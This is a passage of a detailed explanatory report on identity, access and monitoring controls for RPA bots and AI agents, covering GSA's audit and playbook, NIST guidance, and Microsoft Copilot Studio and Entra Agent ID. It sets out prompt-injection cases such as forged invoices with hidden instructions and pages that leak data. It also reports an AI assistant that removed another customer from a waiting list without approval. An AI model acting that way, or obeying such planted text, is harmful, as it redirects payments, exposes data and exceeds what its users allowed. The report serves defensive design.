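An operator could instead argue that the agent's account has no permission to delete records, or that the application holds every deletion until a second person approves it. These limits are on the account and the application, so they apply whether or not the software follows a script. If GSA had set up its bots' accounts or applications this way, it could have made the same argument, which would have been a stronger defence than pointing to the program.

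GSA claimed that it would notice a mass deletion in time. The operator of an AI agent could in principle make the same claim, but it requires an alert or a cap that works, such as one that suspends an account after 20 deletions in an hour. GSA told the auditors that it had relevant controls, but its claim is weakened because it had never built baseline monitoring, the alert system that its own guide had required.

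FedScoop's *GSA risks exposing systems and data due to weaknesses with RPA program*, a news article about the audit, quotes two further arguments from GSA's reply. One is that the agency had to develop its own security rules because no federal guidance existed. But the Federal RPA Community of Practice, a network GSA had established, published its guide to RPA controls in June 2020. GSA's chief financial officer chaired the network at the time. GSA may have meant that no binding guidance existed.

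The other argument is that GSA had avoided any RPA-related security incident. This carries some weight, because a serious data loss from a programme with more than a hundred bots would probably have come to light. It would carry more weight if GSA had carried out its own monitoring and log reviews, since smaller incidents might have gone unnoticed without them.

It is also weak evidence of how safe the same accounts would be for AI agents, which could use permissions that the bots had but their scripts never used.

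### The recommendations in 2025 and 2026

GSA originally planned to carry out the auditors' seven recommendations by 31 July 2025. According to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2025), four were still open on 30 September 2025, and the agency had moved the deadline to 31 August 2026. According to GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), the same four were open on 31 March 2026, and the deadline had not changed. The auditors' list in the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) matches the agency's.

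The four open recommendations ask GSA to:

- assess the whole RPA guide, including whether its monitoring controls work
- develop ways to enforce the guide
- review the security plans of all systems that bots use, to see whether they cover bot access
- review whether the security controls in those plans need updating.

The GSA Office of Inspector General lists only these four recommendations as open on the federal government's site for inspector general reports, which implies that the other three are closed. In those three, the office recommended that GSA make plan updates part of approving new bots, ensure that system owners consider updating their security controls, and create a process for removing custodians' and developers' access. That process had to be added to the RPA guide, so GSA has presumably amended its rules since Revision 3.

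Most of the closed recommendations required GSA to write a new rule or procedure. The open ones require it to examine existing systems and enforce the rules it already has, which the auditors found it had neglected to do.

In June 2026 the auditors closed a different audit of the same programme, which had found in 2023 that GSA lacked evidence for its claim that bots saved more than 240,000 hours of work a year. In its *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026), the GSA Office of Inspector General concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action on that finding, but the review did not cover the security recommendations. The office published no follow-up to the security audit between 27 August and 28 October 2026, and it is unclear whether GSA met its August deadline.

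## How a US government playbook scores bots and AI agents on one scale

GSA's RPA security guide applies only to GSA. For the rest of the federal government, GSA worked with a subcommittee of the federal council of chief information security officers on the *Digital Worker Identity Playbook*, first published in January 2021. The playbook explains how to decide whether software needs its own identity, and how to create, supervise and remove that identity. GSA defines a digital worker as software that performs a business task much as a human user would and uses AI or other autonomous decision-making.

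GSA seems to have meant the playbook to cover ordinary bots, though a strict reader might exclude them because a fixed script decides very little. Federal News Network reported before the release that the playbook would help agencies follow a 2019 White House memo on the identities of automated technologies, including RPA bots. The playbook therefore scores scripted bots and AI agents on the same scale, and the difference between their scores shows how much weight GSA gives to the lack of a fixed script.

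The memo requires these identities to be "distinguishable, auditable, and consistently managed". The playbook suggests how to do that, and its disclaimer says agencies should not treat it as official policy or mandated action. Yet later passages say organisations "SHALL" do certain things, such as make sure a person can halt a digital worker immediately. Given the disclaimer, those passages probably create no new duty, though some cite federal standards that may bind an agency anyway.

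The process has four steps:

1. Score the harm the software could do, and decide whether it needs an identity.
2. Appoint a sponsor and a custodian, and check the access it will have.
3. Record the identity in the agency's directory.
4. Monitor the software, and remove its accounts when the agency no longer needs it.

### An account of its own

GSA found that agencies usually put software through the process they had built for people. The forms required details that a bot doesn't have, such as a workstation location, and had no field for its custodian's name. Some teams could not get a user account for a bot, so they ran it on a service account, which belongs to a program or background process, or on a shared group account.

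GSA prefers an individual user account for each bot because a bot on a service account is hard to tell apart from other software that uses such accounts. *Are You Securing Your Digital Workforce?*, GSA's announcement of the playbook, also criticizes system and group accounts with excessive privileges. The playbook recommends a user ID containing "DW", a field that marks the account as a digital worker's, and the names of the people responsible for it. An auditor who found a bank account number changed under such an ID would know at once that software had made the change and whom to ask about it. GSA's RPA guide, however, lets several bots share an account.

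The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, now gives similar advice for AI agents. In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post, Fisher and Galluzzo write that people commonly give agents their own logins, which makes it unclear who did what. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it.

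### What the sponsor and custodian do

The sponsor, who must be a federal employee, is accountable for the digital worker's compliance. The sponsor appoints a custodian and a backup, decides who may access the worker and answers questions from senior officials. Microsoft also uses the title "sponsor" for a similar role in Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own type of account.

The custodian runs the worker from day to day and may be a contractor. The duties include changing the worker's password, maintaining its access and monitoring its inputs and outputs. GSA also expects the custodian to have about the same level of access as the worker. It doesn't explain why, but a custodian with less access could use the worker to reach records they aren't allowed to open. If the worker's account is too broad, the rule makes the custodian's access broad as well. GSA's auditors found that the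 agency was slow to remove such access after retiring its bots.

Monitoring an AI agent's inputs and outputs takes much more work than monitoring a bot's. One of the playbook's performance targets is for a custodian to spend less than five hours a week managing a digital worker. If an agent enters 1,000 invoices a week, five hours allows 18 seconds for each and no time for other tasks. Checking a sample might be enough for a bot, because a fault in a script tends to recur whenever the same conditions do, but a sample of an agent's work could easily miss one altered bank account number.

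The custodian must also oversee any retraining or tuning of an underlying model, so GSA had learned models in mind. However, a custodian cannot oversee changes a vendor makes to a rented model.

### The invoice job, scored

The score is the sum of six factors. The table applies them to the unattended invoice bot and to a computer-use agent doing the same job, assuming both handle ordinary operational data, stay on the internal network, produce routine internal output and use a standard account.

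| Factor | Possible points | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended or unattended | 0–10 | 10 | 10 |
| Most sensitive data it can access | 0–90 | 5 | 5 |
| Network access | 0–10 | 5 | 5 |
| Effect of its output | 5–90 | 5 | 5 |
| Account privileges | 0–40 | 10 | 10 |
| Acting on its own insights | 0–10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 5–250 | 35 | 45 |

A score up to 35 is Low, 36 to 55 is Moderate, 56 to 90 is High, and above 90 is Critical, so the bot is Low and the agent is Moderate. If the invoices contain personal data, as they might when a supplier is a sole trader working from home, the second factor rises from 5 to 55. The bot then scores 85, which is High, and the agent scores 95, which is Critical.

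The playbook's appendix defines each factor, and two of these scores are open to question. A zero on the last factor is for software that develops insights without acting on them, such as a program that only recommends a diagnosis. Zero is still the nearest fit for a scripted bot, which acts but develops no insights.

The fourth factor matters more because output that may affect other organisations' business scores 25 instead of 5, and according to the appendix, assessors should consider the worst case. An invoice leads to a payment to an outside company, so 25 is defensible for both programs. The bot would then score 55 (Moderate) and the agent 65 (High). An agency could defend a 5 for the bot if staff check its entries before paying anyone.

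An agent may also score higher on the third factor. If its model runs on a vendor's servers, it needs a connection outside the agency as well as inside, which scores 10 instead of 5.

### What each level triggers

| Level | Own identity | Sponsor and custodian renew their acceptance | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Optional | Not required | Not required |
| Moderate | Yes | Every year | Before release and after major changes |
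| High | Yes | Every year | Before release and after any change |
| Critical | Yes | Every six months | Before release and after any change |

Under the playbook, the invoice bot, which scores 35, may need no identity of its own, and nobody has to check whether its account follows least privilege. The agent, which scores 45, needs an identity, a sponsor, a custodian and that check. If they handle personal data, the renewal interval is a year for the bot and six months for the agent, and GSA suggests that the agent's sponsor hold the rank of chief information officer. For High and Critical workers, the agency must also record the range of network addresses they may operate from. Logins also get stronger at higher levels, up to hardware keys.

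The ten points changed the level in these cases because the bot's score was close to a boundary. When personal data is involved and the output affects outsiders, the bot scores 105 and the agent 115, and both are Critical.

### Multi-factor login with nobody there

GSA's *Mapping of NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5 Identification and Authentication Controls* lists federal security controls that require multi-factor login for both ordinary and privileged accounts. Multi-factor login uses two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a physical device. The invoice bot, which starts at six in the morning, can't answer a phone or scan a fingerprint.

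Software can log in with two factors fairly well at the middle of the three levels in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). NIST accepts a secret built into the machine, typically a certificate and its private key, as "something you have", provided that the login method is secure enough. If the bot combined that key with its password from the CyberArk vault, a thief who had only the password could not sign in from another computer. Software can also generate one-time codes, but these would help less if the vault held both the password and the secret used to generate them, because one break-in would expose both.

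The highest level is a poor match for unattended software. It requires a key that nobody can copy out of its hardware, and a fresh login at least every 12 hours. It also requires what NIST calls authentication intent, which means that whoever is signing in must respond explicitly to each request, for example by pushing a button on the key. This is meant to stop malicious software from using the key without its owner's knowledge. On some devices, NIST counts re-entering a PIN as intent. A program that supplied the PIN automatically might satisfy the wording, but malicious software on the same machine could supply it too.

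An agency could have the custodian press the button at the start of the working day and let the software run after that. The invoice job would have to wait until the custodian arrived. NIST also recommends ending a session after 15 idle minutes, so the custodian might have to press the button again after a long gap between invoices.

The playbook's requirement to change passwords also needs some interpretation, because NIST forbids systems from making users change passwords periodically. That rule covers passwords that people choose and memorise or write down, which differ from the random passwords a vault generates.

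Neither a hardware key nor a vault restrains an AI agent after it has signed in. It is still sensible to keep the login away from the model, which a UiPath developer can do by scripting it. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that a feature that lets agents ask people for more information can also collect those people's passwords.

There is still no agreement on what should count as strong authentication for an agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public this question in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They received more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has not yet published finished guidance.

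### Ten points out of 250

Acting without human review adds at most 10 of the 250 points, or 4%. If a person reviews each action first, that drops to 5 points, and the invoice agent scores 40, which is still Moderate.

There is a good argument for such a low weight. Daria Medved, GSA's deputy director for emerging technology when the agency was preparing the playbook, told a webinar that leaving a bot unattended was a minor step compared with the data and systems it could reach. Medved wanted agencies to ask, "How much damage can this digital worker actually do?" The same reasoning applies to autonomy. If an agent's account lacks permission to edit bank details, the system will refuse any attempt to edit them, however strangely the agent behaves. An administrator can also look up what an account permits, which is much easier than predicting what a model will do.

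The score adds 10 points for an agent's autonomy regardless of what its account can access, although the risk from autonomy depends on that access. If the account permits only what the task needs, an agent has no spare permissions to misuse. But if the account can also edit bank details, an agent can do the most harmful thing in the system because it has no script restricting it to the task.

The access part of the score is coarse as well. GSA's definition of a standard account covers any combination of reading, writing, executing and deleting, so the clerk role scores 10 with or without the right to edit bank details. Removing that right would be the most useful change an administrator could make, but it would not lower the score. In one of the playbook's examples, a program that copied Covid-19 figures from public state websites onto a map scores 35, the same as the invoice bot.

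The last factor measures human review but not predictability. A model that can only accept or reject an application and an agent that can click anything on the screen both get 10 points if they act alone. The scoring is especially lenient for attended agents. If an employee watches the invoice agent, it loses the 10 points for running unattended and its score falls to 35, which is Low. It then needs no identity of its own and could work under the employee's login. Fisher and Galluzzo single out this arrangement as a problem because the agent can impersonate the user and has all of that user's access.

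An incident in Australia gives some support to both sides. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, described a press report of an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo. Booking a gym class would be expected to score low, and the harm was small, but a forecast based on the task would have missed what the assistant did. The booking system apparently let one customer's software alter another customer's place, so tighter permissions would have prevented at least the removal.

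Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten password. It could then reach more than the administrator's access records show.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six US and allied agencies, treats behaviour as a risk in its own right. TechInformed lists it among five risk areas, separately from privilege. The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so an invoice agent that handled personal data would probably not be deployed. GSA sets no such limit. Medved gave AI for air-traffic control as an example of a Critical digital worker and said that GSA was not trying to prevent it, only to make sure it had the right identity and controls.

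Medved seems right to me about where the harm comes from, but the argument works only if the assessor looks closely at the access.

The fourth factor already allows for this, since it covers the worst case. An assessor can work out the bot's worst case from its script, but the agent's should include everything the account permits, including bank details. On that reading, the bot could stay at 35 while the agent could score 25 on the fourth factor and 65 in total, two levels higher.

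### Code review for software that has no script

Before a Moderate, High or Critical worker goes live, the sponsor must confirm that someone has reviewed its code. GSA writes that the second step, which includes this review, will "confirm the digital worker will only act as programmed". That is a reasonable aim for the invoice bot, because a reviewer can read its four steps and see that none of them opens the bank details screen.

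A computer-use agent also has code worth reviewing. Reviewers can check which programs the agent may open, whether the model ever receives a password and what makes a run stop. But the model chooses each click, and its billions of numbers can't be reviewed line by line. GSA suggests including design documents in the review to show the reasoning and decision-making intent. Those documents describe what the developers wanted the agent to do, so they are weaker evidence of its behavior than a script would be.

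GSA also tells agencies to reassess the impact level after every code change or update. Switching an agent to a new model would presumably count as an update, but none of the six factors depends on the model, so the reassessment would normally produce the same score.

Testing could replace part of the review. The agency would run the agent on a copy of the accounts payable system, with forged and hostile invoices among the genuine ones, and count its attempts to do something forbidden. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the six agencies called for evaluations designed for agents. The results would be statistical. An agent that attempts a forbidden action in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a single attempt:

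0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

At 200 invoices a day, a 1% rate means about two attempts daily. An attacker who keeps rewriting an invoice until it works could achieve a much higher rate.

Fisher and Galluzzo mention two measures that limit the agent while it runs. A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts what the agent can touch, and a "flight plan" is a set of actions that a person approves in advance. If separate software then blocked every action outside the plan, the plan would largely replace the missing script, and a reviewer would again have something definite to read. But the agent would have to stop and ask for a new plan when it met an unusual invoice.

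Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute. Fisher and Galluzzo compare it to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they accept one, and they expect users to start clicking "allow" out of habit when an agent asks too often. The six agencies reserve human approval for high-impact actions, which at the invoice desk would mean little more than changes to bank details.

The playbook's fourth step adds continuous monitoring with real-time alerts. GSA's auditors found that the agency had never built this control for its own bots. The step also sets a two-hour target for acknowledging an incident. An agent can replace a bank account number in seconds, so an alert would protect the money only if the accounts payable system held payments to a newly changed account long enough for staff to respond.

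## Microsoft Copilot Studio, where an AI agent uses stored passwords

Under GSA's playbook, each agency decides how an AI agent should sign in to the systems it works on. Microsoft has built one sign-in method into Copilot Studio, its product for making AI agents. Copilot Studio's computer use tool lets an agent operate websites and Windows programs with a virtual mouse and keyboard. The person who builds the agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, describes the task in ordinary language. The tool takes a screenshot, a model works out the next step, and the tool clicks, types or scrolls. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent needs help.

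Microsoft previewed the tool in September 2025. In *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available*, Lazrek (2026) announced its full release on 13 May 2026 in all commercial regions of Power Platform, the product family that also includes Power Automate. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, calls the tool's work unattended automation, the term RPA vendors use.

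According to Digital Applied's *Computer-Use Agents Hit GA* (2026), OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had full release status that month. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were available as experimental options. In June, Microsoft still put the tool's success rate at about 80% on web tasks and about 35% on desktop programs. Newer models may well do better.

### Machines shared with Power Automate

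Computer use needs a Windows machine, and Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* lists three options. A company can install Power Automate's desktop software on its own machine, register the machine in Power Automate as it would for an RPA bot, and switch on computer use in the settings. It can instead use a Cloud PC pool, a group of Windows machines in Microsoft's cloud that grows and shrinks with the workload. For quick experiments, it can use a hosted browser, which Microsoft runs but does not recommend for production. The pool and the hosted browser were still in preview in June.

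The agent signs in to the machine through a connection, a saved set of login details like those Power Automate's bots use. If several runs need the same machine, they queue and use it one at a time.

Microsoft recommends dedicating a machine to computer use, to keep out unrelated software and unauthorised users. The queue does not replace a dedicated machine. If a payroll bot and the invoice agent took turns under the same Windows account, and the payroll website kept its user signed in, the agent might be able to open payroll without a password.

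Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft agents can now click and type in apps like a human* (2026) reports that computer use can also hand work over to Power Automate's desktop scripts. Microsoft suggests keeping RPA for stable screens and using an agent where layouts change or decisions get complicated. UiPath gives similar advice for ScreenPlay.

Microsoft (2025) was stricter about a related tool for software developers, strongly recommending that they use it only on low-privilege virtual machines that "do not contain sensitive data or ...". An invoice agent can't follow that advice, because it has to sign in to the accounts payable system. Copilot Studio therefore lets the agent use a password that its model never receives.

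### Signing in without showing the model the password

Suppose the accounts payable system is a website at ap.example.com. In the tool's settings, the maker adds a stored credential, which consists of a username, a password and the website where the tool may use them. For a desktop program, the maker enters the program's name instead of a web address.

Microsoft offers two places to store the password. The maker can type it into the settings, and Power Platform encrypts it and stores it internally. Or the company can keep it in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud credential vault, and the maker enters only the name it is stored under. Whoever links to the vault needs permission to use it.

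A morning's run would then go like this:

1. A schedule starts the agent, which passes the invoice task to computer use.
2. Computer use signs in to the Windows machine with the connection's login.
3. The model opens a browser and goes to ap.example.com, choosing each action from a screenshot.
4. The login page appears. Computer use finds the credential stored for that site and enters it.
5. The accounts payable system opens a session with the account's permissions, and the model goes back to choosing actions.

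Microsoft states that the credentials in step 4 are "never exposed to the AI model", and the tool's limits fit this claim. It can fill in stored passwords on all websites and in most ordinary Windows programs, but it may fail in Java programs or in Citrix, which displays a program running on another computer. A model that had the password could type it into any box it could see, so these limits suggest that separate software has to recognise the password field and fill it in.

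A model that never receives a password can't leak it, even if a forged invoice contains an instruction to copy the password into the notes field. This protects the password better than a UiPath script does, because the script receives it. In the Brazilian experiment by Schulz and colleagues, the agent's prompt contained the doctor's login details, so the model could have repeated them.

A human reviewer can still undo the protection by sending the agent a password. Copilot Studio agents can ask reviewers for missing information, and Microsoft warns that they may ask for something they shouldn't have. Reviewers should therefore never reply with usernames or passwords. Their replies may also stay in the company's records, where other authorised staff could read them.

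Tying the password to a site also guards against fake login pages. If an invoice links to a copy of the login page at ap-example.com, a hurried clerk might not notice the hyphen, but the tool should not supply the password because the address doesn't match the one stored with it.

How well this works depends on how narrowly the maker defines the site. An entry for *.example.com covers every site under that name, including any that an outside contractor runs. Microsoft's examples of desktop program names include its Edge browser, and a password tied to a whole browser would presumably not be limited to one site.

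### What the signed-in agent can do to a supplier's record

The agent is now logged in with the clerk role from the invoice example, and it has all of that role's permissions even though the password is hidden from it. If a forged invoice includes a false notice that the supplier has changed banks, the agent can still replace the supplier's account number.

The protection does make an attacker's work harder. An attacker who can only send forged invoices has to work through the agent, while it is running and on screens it can reach. With a stolen password, the attacker could sign in from another computer at night and keep trying until the company changed it. Even with the protection, an attacker needs only one successful run to redirect a payment.

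A signed-in agent might also give an outsider lasting access to an account, even if neither of them knows the password. Many applications let users change their recovery email address or create an access key for other software. The agent could use either feature this way if the accounts payable system offers it without asking for the password again.

The risk is greater if the maker stores several logins in one tool, such as one for the accounts payable system and one for the bank's payment site. This could defeat separation of duties, as could letting a UiPath bot read two credentials. But a UiPath developer would have to change the script to fetch the second login. In Copilot Studio, the agent may only have to reach the second login page, because the tool supplies a matching credential whenever a login prompt appears.

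Microsoft also promotes reusing stored credentials across several agents and automations. This saves work, but it makes the accounts payable system's own log as hard to interpret as logs of activity by GSA's shared bot accounts.

Invoice processing is one of Microsoft's sample tasks. The agent opens a PDF, copies its contents into a web form and submits the form, and the instructions end with "no confirmation needed". Microsoft's FAQ lists financial transactions among the things the tool isn't intended for. Entering an invoice doesn't move money, so the sample task is compatible with the FAQ if staff approve each payment. Changing a supplier's bank details is much closer to a financial transaction, and a company following the FAQ would remove that permission from the agent's account.

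### The maker's access or the user's

In Copilot Studio, the maker also chooses whose credentials computer use runs under. The default is maker-provided credentials, which Microsoft considers suitable for agents that run by themselves. With the alternative, end-user credentials, each person who uses the agent needs their own access to the machine.

The default comes with a warning that if the maker shares the agent, anyone who uses it "can act with the original author's access on the configured machine". For example, an accounts supervisor might build the invoice agent with a personal Windows login that can open a folder of salary records, then share the agent with five clerks who can't open that folder. A clerk might be able to get the agent to open it, either by asking in the chat or by putting an instruction in one of the values that the agent passes to the tool. The clerk could then read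 the records in the chat, because the tool shares screenshots there of what it is doing.

This arrangement would break UiPath's rule that an attended bot must not have permission to do anything its user could not do alone. Sharing a scripted bot in the same way would still be unwise, but it would be less dangerous because the clerks could run the script under the supervisor's login without being able to give it a different task.

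With end-user credentials, clerks can use the agent only within their own access to the machine, and its actions there are logged under their names. But the agent can open everything the clerk can on that machine, including files unrelated to invoices. End-user credentials also make less sense for a job that starts at six in the morning with no user present.

The choice appears to affect only the login to the machine. The accounts payable password is a separate entry in the tool's settings, so five clerks with five Windows logins could all be using the same accounts payable account. If that account can edit bank details, any clerk might be able to get the agent to change those details, even if the clerk's own account lacks that permission.

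Administrators can block maker-provided credentials with a setting. The setting suits an environment where employees build agents and share them with colleagues. In an environment for unattended work, the setting would presumably also block the option Microsoft recommends.

For the invoice job, it would probably be better for the maker to do what RPA teams already do and create the connection with a Windows account that exists only for this agent and can open only what the job needs. Sharing the agent would then expose very little, because the account would have no personal files or unrelated permissions. Microsoft likewise advises limiting the permissions of the account used for computer use. It is also developing identities specifically for agents. *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists automatic Entra identities as a preview feature, and Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes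 to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced agent accounts in October.

### An allow list that lets other pages open

By default, computer use can operate any website or program on its machine. The maker can turn on an allow list of the sites and programs the agent may use. For the invoice job, these might be ap.example.com, Edge and the PDF reader.

Microsoft explains that the list prevents the model from taking actions on unlisted sites but does not stop it from opening them. In Microsoft's example, the list contains only microsoft.com and Edge. The model can still open Bing through Edge's search bar, because the search bar belongs to a permitted program, but any attempt to click or type on the Bing page fails.

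Microsoft made a firmer promise when it announced the preview, saying that a run would stop automatically if the agent tried to go outside the list. The documentation is the safer guide for a company setting up an agent because it describes the gap in detail.

Opening a page can do harm by itself, in either direction:

- Information can leave. A web address can contain data, such as a supplier's account number after a question mark. If a forged invoice persuades the agent to open an address of that kind, the attacker's server receives the number as soon as the browser requests the page.
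- Instructions can come in. The tool takes a screenshot of whatever is open, so the model may read an attacker's text on a page where it isn't allowed to click. It could then follow that text when it returns to the accounts payable system, where it is allowed to click.

Digital Applied adds that some sites run scripts, set cookies or start a login process when a page loads.

To close the gap, the company has to block the page with something other than the agent's own settings. Microsoft recommends using Intune, its device management service, to set a policy that limits Edge on the agent's machine to approved sites. That policy doesn't apply to other browsers, so the company also needs to control which programs can run. Microsoft suggests doing this with Application Control, a Windows feature. A company firewall that blocks unapproved addresses for the whole machine would achieve much the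 same, whichever program made the request.

A company can apply the recommended Intune policies to a Cloud PC pool, and to its own machines if it has enrolled them in Intune. According to Microsoft, the company's Intune policies do not manage the hosted browser, so this fix isn't available there.

Even a complete block on other sites does not limit what the agent does within a permitted one, and the same is true of GSA's allow list. An entry for a website automatically includes all its pages, so allowing ap.example.com allows both the page for entering invoices and the page for editing bank details.

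### When the agent asks for help

The maker can name reviewers for the agent to contact by Outlook email. The agent may email them when a value is missing, an instruction is ambiguous, or the model detects text that looks like an attempt to manipulate it. The run pauses until a reviewer answers. If nobody answers before the deadline, the run stops, which is the right default for work that affects suppliers' money.

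According to Microsoft's FAQ, the model's own probabilistic behaviour triggers these requests. Lazrek describes checkpoints for "decisions that require an operator's approval", but a company can't list those decisions and have the tool enforce the list. The requests may not come when a person would want a pause, and they don't guarantee that the agent will follow the company's rules. Microsoft tells customers not to rely on them as a fail-safe.

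An agent may send a request if it detects signs that a bank change is forged. If it treats the forged change as genuine, it has no missing value or ambiguity to report, so it saves the new account number without sending a request. A hold in the accounts payable system that keeps every bank change inactive until a second employee confirms it would catch both cases, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent detects the forgery.

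Reviewers may also lack the information they need to judge a request. Microsoft warns that a reviewer other than the person running the agent probably can't see the agent's activity, and so can't properly verify the request. A company that wanted an independent check might end up with a supervisor approving changes based only on the text of an email.

Graebel, a company that manages employees' moves between countries, checks requests before the agent starts. The requests arrive as free-form emails, which staff used to type into Graebel's own system. Earlier RPA bots were too rigid to handle the variety of emails. In the new process, as Lazrek describes it, software extracts the important data from an email into a structured form and validates the request against Graebel's business rules before the agent enters anything on screen. Exceptions and low-confidence cases go to a person.

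This is a customer story from the vendor and gives no error rates, but the order of the steps is sensible. At the invoice desk, separate software could read the supplier number, invoice number, date and amount, and check them against the purchase order. The agent would then receive four values instead of a whole PDF, which would leave much less room for a hidden instruction. It would also not need to open the bank details screen, although the account would still permit it.

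### What the session log keeps

Copilot Studio can record each run as a series of screenshots that an investigator can step through. Microsoft says the tool also logs the type, screen position and time of every action, and records the websites, programs and credentials the agent used. While the maker is testing the agent, the tool shows the model's reasoning beside its actions.

A logged click is hard to interpret without a screenshot of what the agent clicked on. Microsoft lets a company store the full record, leave out only the screenshots, or store a minimal record. Leaving out the screenshots protects suppliers' data from people who read the log, but it could make the log nearly useless for finding out what the agent changed.

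Microsoft keeps these logs for seven days by default. If the agent replaces a supplier's account number on 1 March and the company pays its invoices after 30 days, the supplier would probably notice the missing payment in April, several weeks after the screenshots were deleted. An administrator can extend the period or keep the logs indefinitely, and can separately send audit logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product. For an invoice agent, the retention period should at least cover the payment terms plus the time a supplier might take to complain.

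According to Microsoft's April 2026 slides, *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio*, only the agent's owner can open the saved screenshots and messages. This keeps other staff from seeing confidential screens, but it also makes the person who built the agent the one best placed to check it. RPA programmes try to avoid that by having different people develop, test and operate a bot. The copy in Purview is therefore useful to an auditor even if the owner reviews every run.

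### Which controls came from RPA

Most of Copilot Studio's controls have a close precedent in RPA, and Microsoft has changed several of them for a model that chooses its own actions.

| Control | Precedent in RPA | What is different for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machine | GSA keeps bots off employees' workstations | Nothing in the control itself |
| Limited account | Least privilege for bot accounts | No script narrows what the account permits |
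| Stored password | UiPath with CyberArk | The tool enters it without giving it to the model |
| Maker or end-user login | Unattended and attended bots | Users may be able to ask for new tasks |
| Allow list | GSA's approved websites | The tool checks individual actions, but pages still open |
| Review request | A script sends unknown suppliers to a clerk | The model decides when to ask |
| Session log | Job logs | Screenshots show steps that nobody wrote down in advance |

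Keeping the password from the model is the best of the changes. It addresses a risk that a bot's script posed only if a developer was careless or malicious, and it works even if the model misbehaves. The screenshots are also an improvement, since the agent has no script for an investigator to read, but they help only after the agent has acted.

The invoice bot's script sent every invoice from an unknown supplier to a clerk because a developer had written that rule. Copilot Studio's agent requests human review based on its model's assessment of the situation. It can therefore request help in situations that no developer foresaw, but it doesn't guarantee that a clerk will see every invoice from an unknown supplier. The company can restore that guarantee by checking the supplier number in ordinary code before the agent starts and sending any invoice that fails the check to the clerk.

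## Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a separate kind of account for AI agents

The invoice agent in Copilot Studio signs in to the accounts payable system with the same kind of account a bot uses. Microsoft also offers an account made specifically for AI agents through Entra Agent ID, an addition to Entra, the directory where many companies keep their users, groups and applications. A company that already manages its bot accounts well may wonder what it would gain by switching.

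### How an agent gets a token

Microsoft calls the new account an agent identity. It has an identifier, a display name and permissions, but no password, key or certificate. Those credentials belong to an agent identity blueprint, a template that a company uses to create one or more agent identities. The agent presents a token instead of typing a password. The token is a signed digital pass that Entra issues and other services check.

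Suppose the company keeps its incoming invoices as files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud:

1. An administrator adds a blueprint named Invoice Agent to the company's directory. Entra creates a blueprint principal, the object that acts for the blueprint there.
2. The principal creates an agent identity, and the administrator gives that identity permission to read the invoice files.
3. When a run starts, the agent's software uses the blueprint's credential, such as a certificate, to prove itself to Entra.
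4. The blueprint vouches for the agent identity, and Entra issues a token in the agent identity's name.
5. The software presents the token to the file store, which checks what the agent identity may do.

When a clerk uses the agent through a chat window, Entra can issue a token that names the clerk as its subject and the agent identity as its actor. A service that reads both names can record that the agent acted for that clerk, whereas an ordinary bot account gives the service only one name to record.

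An agent identity has no password to steal, but that makes the blueprint's credential more valuable to a thief. Microsoft warns that anyone who compromises that credential affects every agent identity under the blueprint. Its guide to design patterns recommends one blueprint for agents that share code, run in the same place and have the same level of security. An agent that enters invoices and another that approves payments might fit that description. Each would have only its own permissions, but a thief who stole the blueprint's certificate could obtain tokens for both, so a company that cares about separation of duties should give them separate blueprints.

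Some Microsoft services, including Exchange mail and Teams, may require a user account. For these, the company can pair an agent identity with an agent's user account, which can have a mailbox and an entry in the company's address list. Each of these accounts belongs to exactly one agent identity.

### Owner, sponsor and manager

Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent among three roles. The owner handles its technical configuration. The sponsor is accountable to the business for the agent and decides whether it should continue, but doesn't need technical rights over it. The manager is responsible for the paired user account, much as a line manager is responsible for an employee. GSA's playbook also has a sponsor, and its custodian is closest to Microsoft's owner.

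Entra can make an agent's access expire. An administrator puts permissions, such as membership of a security group, into an access package with an end date. As Microsoft describes it, the sponsor receives a notice before that date and can ask for an extension. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access. At GSA, by contrast, people kept their access to retired bots for months because no one removed it.

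When a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager. This ensures that somebody is responsible for the agent, although the manager may know nothing about it. Whether every agent starts with a sponsor is less clear. Microsoft describes a sponsor as a requirement on one page of its documentation but writes on another only that agent identities "can have" one. A company should check that each of its agents has a sponsor, because otherwise Entra has no sponsor to send an expiry notice to.

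### Microsoft's case against the older accounts

Bots have generally used either a service account or an ordinary user account. Entra's version of a service account is a service principal, which represents an application in the directory. Microsoft recommends neither service principals nor ordinary user accounts for AI agents.

Microsoft says it designed service principals for "static, deterministic workloads", meaning programs that change little and do the same thing each time. Nobody has to name a sponsor for a service principal, and no blueprint manages them as a group. With a blueprint, an administrator can disable every invoice agent at once or withdraw one permission from all of them. This matters more if a company has many agents, and Microsoft expects some companies to create and destroy large numbers of them quickly.

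Its objections to ordinary user accounts are more practical. Microsoft lists three controls that work badly when software uses an account meant for a person:

- Sign-in policies may demand a second factor, an approved device or acceptance of terms of use, which an agent can't provide as a person would.
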